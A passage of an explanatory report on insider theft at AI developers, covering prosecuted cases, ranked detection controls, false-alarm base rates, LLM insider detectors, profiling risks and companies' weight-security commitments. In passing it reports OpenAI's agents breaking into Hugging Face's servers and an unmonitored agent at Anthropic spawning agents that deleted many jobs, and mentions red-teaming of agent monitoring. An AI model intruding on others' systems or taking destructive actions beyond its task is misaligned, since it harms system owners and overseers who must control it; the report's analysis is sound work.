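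OpenAI had records that might have looked suspicious together, including Alfozan's questions to an internal tool. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some of these questions mentioned "leadership and exec" locations. Software that compared the questions with his job and with camera footage near the executive room could have raised an alarm in September 2026. Before anyone found the recorder, though, a security team would have had little reason to build that comparison.

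### Asking about outside work

Google's employment agreement barred work that competed with its business, so Ding should have told Google about the job offer from the Beijing start-up Rongshu when he received it in June 2022. A regular declaration of outside interests could have prompted him to do so then, a few weeks after his first upload. But it would have relied on his honesty, and he said no when Fuller, acting for Google, asked him on 8 December 2023 whether he had another job.

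Searching public information would have been a better check. Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October 2023, and MiraclePlus published his biography, including his work at Google, on 25 November. A search for Google's name in start-up announcements could have found the biography that day, 34 days before the tip and a week before he uploaded the 66 files. Finding the company itself in October would have required searching Chinese business records for his name, which other people may share.

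CISA's guidance treats both co-workers and software as means of detection. Ding's former intern knew that he was travelling while his badge was in use, but she thought scanning a colleague's badge was common. Employees are more likely to report a request to scan someone else's badge if the company has told them why it matters.

### Checking meeting rooms

Room checks are the only control here aimed at recorded speech. Staff can inspect sockets, screens and furniture before a sensitive meeting, and specialists can scan for radio signals. According to the US Department of Justice, the recorder at OpenAI was in a USB port on the back of a television. Anyone who looked behind the screen could have seen that something was plugged in.

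OpenAI believes the recorder had been there since about 28 September 2026. A daily inspection could have found it that evening or the next day, one or two days sooner than staff did. A weekly inspection would have taken three or four days on average, longer than staff took. A lock that opened only for the executives and assistants who could book the room might have prevented the installation.

A scan for wireless devices might also have found the recorder. Kanchwala reports that a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife allegedly received prompts about improving "live listening" and about the device's MAC address, the identifier a device uses on a local network. The recorder may therefore have had a wireless connection. If it did, a scan on 28 September could have listed it among unknown devices nearby. If it only saved sound to its memory card, a scan would have had no signal to detect.

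Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings, and this recorder was probably not in place for most of them. Inspecting an empty room can't reveal a device that someone later brings to the meeting.

### Why controls built for model weights would have missed these files

Limits on outgoing data suit model weights because weights are large. The secrets Ding took would be only about six megabytes as plain text. Even at a generous one megabyte for each of the 4,374 screenshots, his whole collection of 14,000 pages would come to about 4.4 gigabytes, so a limit of ten gigabytes a day would have let all of it out in a single day. Ding spread it over 346 days, at an average of about 13 megabytes a day, or roughly the size of a few photographs.

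Google could have lowered the limit, but not enough to catch copying reliably. On the same assumptions, the first 129 files totaled roughly 450 megabytes. A limit below that would block many ordinary video files but still let through a complete training pipeline, which may be only two megabytes.

Two-person approval suits model weights because few people need to copy them, so requests are rare enough for a second person to consider each one. It would work less well for design documents, which Ding's job required him to read. If 160,000 employees each opened ten such documents a day, Google would need 1.6 million approvals daily, and reviewers would grant most of them without thinking.

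The same rule would be more practical for material leaving the company. Engineers seldom have a good reason to send internal documents to a personal account, so a company could require a colleague's approval each time. Ding would then have had to explain his upload of 129 PDFs to a colleague in May 2022. This check could still fail, because a colleague may approve an upload as a favour, just as the intern scanned Ding's badge at the door.

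### The controls, ranked

The ranking covers eight of the nine cases compared earlier. It leaves out Ghandali because Google's security systems caught her, and nobody has disclosed which signal they detected. All the entries are inferences. "Probably" means the known facts fit the control, and "possibly" means the result depends on something that isn't public, such as which device the person used. Zhang is listed under look-back reviews because one caught him.

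| Rank | Control | Probably caught or stopped | Possibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device monitoring with alarms | 5: Ding, Li, Fraiture, Employee X, Levandowski | 3: Alfozan, Liu, Zhang |
| 2 | Look-back over the whole employment, repeated after the last day | 5: Ding, Li, Employee X, Levandowski, Zhang | 2: Fraiture, Liu |
| 3 | Alerts on uploads to personal accounts | 3: Ding, Li, Employee X | 1: Alfozan |
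| 4 | Combined badge, login, travel and employment records | 2: Ding, Liu | 2: Alfozan, Zhang |
| 5 | DLP that matches content | 1: Ding | 6: Li, Fraiture, Alfozan, Employee X, Levandowski, Zhang |
| 6 | Cutting access at notice, and checking that it worked | 1: Liu | 2: Fraiture, Employee X |
| 7 | Meeting-room checks | 1: Alfozan, for one recorder | 0 |
| 8 | Disclosure of outside work, with public searches | 0 | 1: Ding |
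| 9 | Least privilege | 0, though it could have reduced what Ding and Li took | 0 |
| 10 | Weight controls: a limit of ten gigabytes a day, or two-person approval | 0 | 0 |

With a 90-day window, look-back reviews would lose Ding and fall to four cases. With 30 days they would lose Levandowski too.

Device monitoring and the look-back would probably have caught the same number of cases, but device monitoring would have caught them much earlier. It could have raised an alarm on the first day in all five of its cases, whereas a look-back only starts when someone resigns. Content matching ranks low partly because some facts are missing. If the software ran on laptops and could open archives, it might do about as well as device monitoring.

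No single control covers all eight cases. The smallest set that probably would has four controls. Device monitoring covers five cases, look-back reviews add Zhang's, combining records to check active accounts against former employees adds Liu's, and room checks add the recorder behind OpenAI's television. Alfozan's alleged photographs and earlier recordings would probably still have gone unnoticed.

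## What does closer monitoring cost in false alarms and trust?

A company that monitors all its staff for theft will mostly flag honest people, because so few employees steal. In the hypothetical example below, a fairly accurate monitor raises about 375 false alarms for every thief it catches. Reviewing only the people who leave cuts that number to about three, but misses thieves who stay.

Closer monitoring takes up analysts' time. It may also put staff under suspicion because of where they were born, reduce their privacy, or make them hesitate to change jobs or raise a safety concern.

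### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and two of them steal from it in a given year. Its monitor catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees each month. All these numbers are invented. Over a year, they give:

False alarms: 4,998 × 12 × 1% ≈ 600

Thieves caught: 2 × 80% = 1.6

Only about one alarm in 376 concerns a thief. The base rate, meaning the share of employees who steal, is here only one in 2,500, so a 1% error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than true ones. This is known as the base-rate problem.

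Now suppose the company checks only the 500 people who leave each year, once each, and both thieves are among them:

False alarms: 498 × 1% ≈ 5

Thieves caught: 2 × 80% = 1.6

About one alarm in four now concerns a thief. False alarms fall by a factor of 120 because the company checks a tenth as many people, and checks each of them once instead of twelve times. Checking all 5,000 employees once a year would produce only about 50 false alarms, and it would also cover people who stay. These comparisons assume that one check catches as many thieves as twelve.

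The example favors leaver reviews by assuming that both thieves leave that year. Linwei Ding stayed at Google for 19 months after his first known upload. If only one thief leaves, the review catches 0.8 thieves on average, with the same five false alarms. The example also assumes that honest leavers look no more suspicious than other honest employees, although many people copy payslips and family photographs in their last week. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of honest leavers, there would be 25 false alarms.

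Six hundred false alarms a year can involve fewer than 600 people, because the monitor can flag the same person more than once. If the errors fall at random each month, it flags about 570 honest employees at least once during the year. If they fall on the same people every month, it flags 50 employees 12 times each.

A large AI developer could investigate 600 alarms with one analyst. At two hours each, they would take 1,200 hours, which is less than a working year. It would be harder to keep that analyst attentive after several hundred inquiries into honest colleagues.

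### What Google's own detector can find

Google has used an insider detector called Facade since 2018, so it was in service throughout Ding's uploads. It compares each person with the people who usually open a given document (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). It uses data on who shares a manager, attends the same meetings or reviews the same code. If an engineer opens a file that nobody close to them uses, Facade scores the access as more suspicious.

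The designers wanted very few false alarms. They calculated that at a company that logs ten million events a day, a 0.1% error rate would produce 10,000 alerts a day, and analysts would soon ignore them.

To test Facade, 15 of Google's more than 100,000 employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as unpublished AI research or plans for a new device. If analysts audited the ten people Facade ranked as most suspicious each day, and always recognised an attacker, they would find three or four of the 15 volunteers in about 140 audits. Few companies have 15 thieves active at once, so analysts would normally find a thief in an even smaller share of audits.

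The test also suited Facade because the volunteers looked outside their own areas. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect a rogue employee who opens sensitive files directly related to their job, and that Google relies on other defences for that. This may explain why Facade didn't expose Ding, whose job gave him access to chip documents. Facade also scores the files people open, but not their uploads.

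### What language models add

Most public research on insider detection uses simulated logs because companies rarely release real ones. These logs usually come from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that also studied departing employees. The proportion of insiders varies widely among CERT's simulated companies. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes that version r6.2 of the data has five insiders and 3,995 normal users, or one insider in 800 people. Version r5.2 has 99 insiders among 2,000 people, or about one in 20.

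The two main results researchers report are precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of malicious activity that the detector finds. Unlike recall, precision depends on how rare thieves are, and many studies test on data in which malicious activity is common.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, reported a precision of 97.5% on CERT r5.2 after limiting the number of harmless samples. Their system combines the verdicts of several language models and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless samples. For both figures to hold, roughly 40% of the test samples must have been malicious. At the same error rates, precision would be about 5% if one sample in 1,000 were malicious.

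*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 385 log lines that included four malicious entries. Both models found all four, but more than nine in ten of their alarms were false.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested systems in which one language model scored short stretches of activity for risk and another decided which were malicious. About 46% of the test samples were malicious, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 46%. The best system reached 48.6%, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless samples. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that precision would be lower on realistic data.

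Two other papers report better results, but these should be read with some care. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports F1 scores higher than both precision and recall, although F1 combines the two and should lie between them. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which combines several kinds of evidence about each person, describes CERT's simulated data as real. Its results imply that the framework caught 57 of 70 insiders and wrongly flagged 42 other people.

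*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from another simulated company. In one scenario, an attacker phones a colleague called Chris and then signs in to Chris's account. All ten models detected the attack, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because his normal sessions had continued that day from his usual devices. During a period before any misconduct, most of the models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 flagged 39.

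| Test | Data | Malicious share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CERT r5.2 | Roughly 40% of samples (inferred) | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| *Insight-LLM* | CERT r4.2 | Unclear | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach*, Sonnet 3.7 | 385 log lines | 1% of lines | 9.4% | 100% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach*, GPT-4o | 385 log lines | 1% of lines | 2.3% | 100% |
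| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* | CERT r4.2 | 70 insiders | 57.6% | 81.4% |
| Flynt, eight of ten models | Simulated company | Two insiders, about 48 other people | 66.7% | 100% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | CERT r5.2 | 46% of samples | 48.6% | 94.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some studies count people and others count log entries or short stretches of activity.

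Even a high score on realistic proportions might not carry over to a real company. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that CERT's simulated employees behave too predictably, so studies based on them underestimate false alarms. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Chimera*, where they had AI agents act out a month of work in 20-person organisations. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the agents' logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT. These logs are simulated too, so the drop at a real company could be larger or smaller. Some high scores also rely on information that a security team would not have. According to *ADSAGE* (2020), the study with the best result on one common measure told its detector which users would later quit.

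Results from inside companies are scarce. Li and colleagues say their system cut manual log review by about 90% at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, but they don't say how many thefts it found or missed there. The reduction alone doesn't show that the system detects theft, because skipping 90% of the logs at random would save as much work.

Many of these tests used small or old models, and current ones would probably do better. Current models might be most useful for investigating alarms rather than raising them, since a model that can check an innocent explanation in minutes makes 600 false alarms much less work to investigate. But Chris's case shows that such a model must also be able to clear people.

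A detector may also react to who someone is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied detectors that score each working day by how badly a language model predicts that day's record. The record included the person's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. When Angdembay left those fields out of the score, the chance that a detector ranked an insider's day of misconduct above one of the same person's normal days rose from 68% to 85%, where random guessing would get 50%. Including the fields had partly obscured the misconduct. A person who differs from most colleagues could therefore get a high score while behaving as they usually do. In the example of 5,000 staff, they could be one of the 50 people the monitor flags every month.

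### Suspicion by nationality

Nationality is a poor reason to flag employees, even if every thief comes from the same country. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from one country and both thieves are among them. Flagging all 1,000 would raise 998 false alarms, compared with 600 from the monitor.

The main warning is the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and targeted Chinese economic espionage. By September 2021 it had brought 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and won four convictions, none of which involved evidence of espionage or theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Outside universities, prosecutors had four convictions or guilty pleas from 16 prosecutions over espionage or trade secrets. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted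 academics, most accused of making false statements or filling out government forms incorrectly. About 90% of the initiative's cases involved people of Chinese descent, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation cited in WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*.

Low conviction counts for the China Initiative partly reflect cases that were still open. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that several guilty verdicts involved clear economic espionage or technology theft. Defenders of such programmes can also point out that a foreign government may find it easier to pressure someone who has family in that country.

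Studies of the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding, cover a longer period. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015 and concluded that those of Chinese or other Asian descent were twice as likely to be innocent as others. Kim (2021) extended the analysis to 2020 in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*. One in four of the Asian Americans charged were never convicted, according to The China Project's *Calls to end 'China Initiative' intensify after Anming Hu acquittal*. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that defendants with Chinese names were more often acquitted or had their cases dismissed, but those found guilty received harsher punishments on average.

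This research inferred race from names, and a defendant who isn't convicted isn't necessarily innocent. More frequent dismissals could mean that prosecutors charged Asian defendants on weaker evidence, or that the evidence was abroad and harder to obtain. The first explanation seems more likely for the academic cases, where the charges were often about paperwork.

Companies can reduce the risk by using employees' conduct to decide whom to investigate. Ding's uploads and undisclosed start-up would have been worth investigating whatever country the start-up was in. A foreign connection might later help explain such conduct.

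Managers' suspicions are harder to handle. One led Apple to Xiaolang Zhang, but a manager can easily find someone evasive because of an accent or a travel plan. Apple also had network records that could have cleared Zhang had the suspicion been wrong. An automatic rule applied to everyone is fairer in principle, provided someone checks its results. Kantchelian and colleagues write that Google tests whether Facade's alarms over-represent certain categories of employees, but they don't name the categories.

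### Privacy, job moves and shared research

The most intrusive controls don't always catch the most. An alert on uploads to personal accounts needs only the number of uploads and their destination, whereas content matching has to scan the files themselves. Device monitoring can record a lot of private information if people use a work laptop for banking or to message a doctor.

A company can limit what it collects. Facade uses no data from personal accounts or general browsing and excludes meetings marked private. Angdembay notes that CERT's guidance separates noticing an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and stresses confidentiality. A company could follow that guidance by hiding an employee's name until an analyst has found a reason to continue. But a monitor that collects no data from personal accounts can't detect what happens to a file after it arrives in one.

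Job moves are a sensitive subject in California, where many AI developers are based and the law protects people's freedom to join a competitor. Employers can review copied files without restricting that freedom, because the review covers what someone took, not where they are going. It can also help honest engineers by giving them evidence that they took nothing.

A company could use reviews of departing employees to frighten people out of leaving. According to one report of the ruling in xAI's suit against OpenAI, two of the people xAI pointed to had simply changed jobs. Giving everyone who leaves the same review, whether they go to a rival or a university, would make this kind of intimidation harder. It would also cover people who don't say where they are going.

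Researchers also have reason to worry because useful work often crosses team boundaries. The volunteers who tested Facade read unpublished AI research outside their own areas, as curious researchers also do. Facade allows for some of this by giving less weight to unusual activity when several people with similar colleagues do the same thing at about the same time. This adjustment doesn't help the first person to see a connection between two projects. Tighter access lists raise fewer alarms about that person, but only by denying them access to the second project.

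### When a rule against leaks meets a safety concern

If a company treats an employee who sends documents to an outside safety group the same way as one who sends them to a rival, it could discourage people from reporting dangers, even unintentionally. It could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext for punishing people who report dangers.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised fears of both false alarms and lost trust. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October and said that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. Two days before that report, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room, but the reports of the dismissals don't connect the two events or accuse the researchers of stealing trade secrets.

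A week later, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gave both accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't describe the violations.

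The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

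The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge what happened, an outsider would need to see the policy, the material and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff, none of which is in the ABC News article.

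In their letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety inside OpenAI. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who are unsure what was allowed may avoid even acceptable disagreement.

US law gives immunity to people who report suspected lawbreaking to officials or lawyers, but this doesn't cover reports to a group such as METR, and a model that is becoming harder to monitor may not break any law. A company can still name the outside groups that staff may talk to, state what staff may share with them and record each approval. A security analyst who saw files going to METR could then check within minutes whether anyone had authorised the transfer, and an employee accused of leaking could point to the same record.

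## What do AI developers and regulators now require against theft by staff?

The leading AI developers' published commitments on insiders mostly concern model weights, but no company or prosecutor in the nine cases compared earlier has accused anyone of taking weights. European and Californian rules also focus on weights. Anthropic has published the most detail, but its main security standard leaves out the employees with the closest access to the weights.

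Most of the commitments appear in frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will stop its most capable models from contributing to catastrophes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve of them, lists the security of model weights as a shared component. A developer may also protect its source code and chip designs with measures it describes only in court, as xAI and Google have done.

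### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, $1 million and several months |
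| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

RAND's security levels group insiders with crime syndicates, although an insider may not need a syndicate's money. Linwei Ding, for example, used a work laptop, a notes application and a personal cloud account. The levels also cover only model weights. RAND addressed training methods two years later, in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

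Developers have since adapted RAND's security levels. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. RAND places both groups at level 3, so Google seems to have committed to only part of that level.

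Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, with security roughly at SL4 for developers whose models could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations alone, because it thinks the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

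### The employees Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's current protections for its strongest models are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Originally, the only insiders this standard did not require security against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Opus 4, released the same month, was the company's first model under the standard.

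Anthropic gave two reasons for the change, both of which are still in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the overall risk.

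The first reason rests on a comparison of two dangers, which doesn't show that the second is small. A single thief could publish the weights, giving any number of people a model without safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped listing required controls for future levels. It kept ASL-3 as a description of its existing protections, along with the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. In its risk report that month, Anthropic defined these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it covers a junior engineer who can request an hour on such a system but not a trained spy in the sales department who can't.

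Under this definition, Xuechen Li would probably have been outside the standard's scope if he had done the same job at Anthropic, because people who train a model normally use systems that process its weights. Ding's position is less clear. His software ran AI workloads, but the public record doesn't show whether he could access the weights of Google's models.

Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't protect against them or the most capable state attackers, and said that no other frontier developer could either.

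### What Anthropic's controls would catch

The February report names ten controls on weights. Six of them mainly hinder an outsider who has malware or a stolen password:

- a list of approved software
- hardware security keys
- a list of approved devices
- hourly sign-ins for privileged accounts
- separation between networks
- a rule that rejects sensitive requests from unapproved locations

An employee with an approved laptop and a valid key already satisfies most of these controls. Three more limit how fast data can leave, who can get access without a colleague's approval, and where anyone can store the weights. They would do little to stop someone taking a two-megabyte code file, unless Anthropic also requires approval for access to the code. Only the tenth, central monitoring with automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, would have had a good chance of exposing uploads like those in the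 Google and xAI cases. In the August report, according to the same blog post, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

Anthropic's older plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, fit the known cases better. Anthropic planned to set separate permissions for training techniques and for hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), monitor access to "high value IP", encourage staff to report insider risks, and regularly sweep its offices for listening devices. Such a sweep might have found the recorder at OpenAI. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

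Anthropic has a newer goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027 and using AI tools to search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Searching every record would address the most common failure in the known cases, which is that nobody acts on records the company already has. Google's record of Ding's uploads, for example, went unaddressed for 587 days. The benefit depends on what Anthropic treats as critical, which presumably includes training code but may not include product plans or supplier contracts. Like any staff-wide monitoring, the searches would also raise problems with false alarms and privacy.

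Anthropic calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and a 2026 incident showed that its monitoring still had gaps. The blogger reports that an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

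Anthropic has made other changes that would hinder theft by staff. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company said it was responding to its models' appeal to well-resourced attackers and the growing number of its own AI agents, so staff theft was not the main motive. Blocking traffic from a cluster doesn't stop uploads from a work laptop, the route Ding used and Li allegedly used.

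In July it also narrowed guaranteed access to its complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. This applies the principle of least privilege to a document, which is unusual in these policies.

Contractors have misused their access at Anthropic without reaching the model weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it that day. Google also learned about Ding from an outside tip.

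### What the other four developers promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes the company's security. It gives model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets. The examples do not include research ideas or conversations with governments, which prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan may have recorded. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and a requirement that more than one person approve access. The framework also mentions "personnel risks" alongside network and device risks.

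The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal access after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some technology on offline computers, and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them. Staff working on a secret project also reportedly had to check that a colleague belonged to it before discussing it in a shared office. This rule is the clearest example of a developer protecting conversations. It limits who hears about a project, but it doesn't prevent a recorder hidden in a room from picking up a conversation among authorised staff.

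OpenAI has made other security changes because of what its models can do. In 2026, while discussing its Astra model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI said it had added controls in June 2025 as its models approached a threshold for biological risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the decisions. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that a new version of the framework had not yet appeared as of August 2026.

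Google's Level 2+ is the most explicit recent addition of insider measures. It came after a jury convicted Ding and a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, but the timing alone doesn't show that either case prompted it. The framework deals with severe risks from highly capable models, and its security measures are meant to prevent theft of those models. The chip drawings and data-centre software that Ding took can't be misused in the same way, so a better rating under the framework wouldn't necessarily mean that Google protects such material better.

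xAI's timing was unfortunate. It published xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August 2025, nine days after it says it discovered Li's copying and eight days before it sued him. xAI stated there that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. An employee acting alone is a non-state actor, and xAI would later accuse Li of taking the whole code base. Both statements can be true only if "critical model information" excludes the source code.

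xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced that document in December, and its introduction describes the company's approach to information security in the same general words. The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dates from 30 June and sorts the company's concerns into abuse of its models, bad tendencies in the models themselves, and abilities that have both good and bad uses. An employee who copies training code for a competitor doesn't fit any of the three.

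In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta commits to having tested safeguards in place before it develops or deploys a model that would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios. It also plans to show outsiders that the safeguards are sufficient. These commitments, too, apply only to dangerous models, but an insider can take a valuable document long before any model becomes that dangerous.

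Google, xAI and OpenAI have said little publicly about what they changed after their cases. The clearest change is at OpenAI, which had a camera working in its executive meeting room within five days after the recorder was found. Companies have some reason to stay silent, since a thief could use a list of new controls to learn what to avoid.

### Who checks

Few outsiders test whether these measures would catch a thief. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't assess how well its security works. Anthropic must have an outsider review a full risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also require an outside review of all or part of any risk report, but that review may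 stay private. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. In early 2026, a METR employee ran a more practical test, spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and finding several new weaknesses. A similar exercise could test how well a company monitors its staff.

OpenAI undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor checks over several months whether a company's chosen controls are operating. xAI told the court that it also complied with SOC 2, but it took 17 days to find Li's alleged upload. Google's framework relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability, according to the analysis of it.

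In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and gave xAI a failing grade. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades safety practices as a whole, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company would notice an employee copying files.

### What the law asks for

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the code, developers should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. Its measures include training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and background checks on people who could gain access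 to unreleased model weights.

METR has written example frameworks to show what compliance might look like. An earlier one set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The August version (METR, 2025), issued after the EU published the final code, instead requires protection against specified threat actors. It still requires encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insiders. A developer can skip these measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for safety, because stealing such a model gives a criminal nothing new, but not for trade secrets, since the training code behind a mediocre model may still be worth a great deal to a competitor.

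California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", so the law explicitly covers insiders, but it leaves the choice of measures to the company. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. None of the nine cases would have met that test, so the law wouldn't have required any of the companies to report them.

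SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which makes a company less likely to treat a safety report as a leak. The protection applies mainly to reports made to the authorities or inside the company, not to reports made to an evaluator such as METR.

In the known cases, the US federal government has acted mainly after the fact, through investigations, prosecutions and sanctions. The OpenAI arrest came nine days after staff found the recorder. Constantin linked the arrest to the 2026 presidential memorandum on superintelligence.

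### Should weights come first?

Developers have good reasons to protect weights first. Whoever steals them can immediately run the finished model without its safeguards, and a resulting attack could harm people with no connection to the developer. The theft of a chip design mainly hurts its owner, who already has a commercial reason to prevent it. Safety rules are most needed where a company's carelessness would also harm others. Weights are also easier to defend because the files are so large.

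None of the nine cases involved stolen weights, but this doesn't prove that it is wrong to prioritize protecting them. The controls may have worked, or engineers who change jobs may have little use for weights, since a new employer can absorb code and methods into its own work but can't easily explain where a finished model came from. The known cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they would not include a theft of weights that nobody noticed.

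The strongest criticism starts from the premise that safety should come first. A reckless group could acquire a dangerous model by stealing its weights or, more slowly, by stealing the methods used to train it. A developer that guards its weights closely but lets thousands of employees read its methods therefore protects against only the faster route. Methods are harder to protect, as the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explains, but Anthropic's 2024 plans show that a company can at least restrict and monitor access to them.

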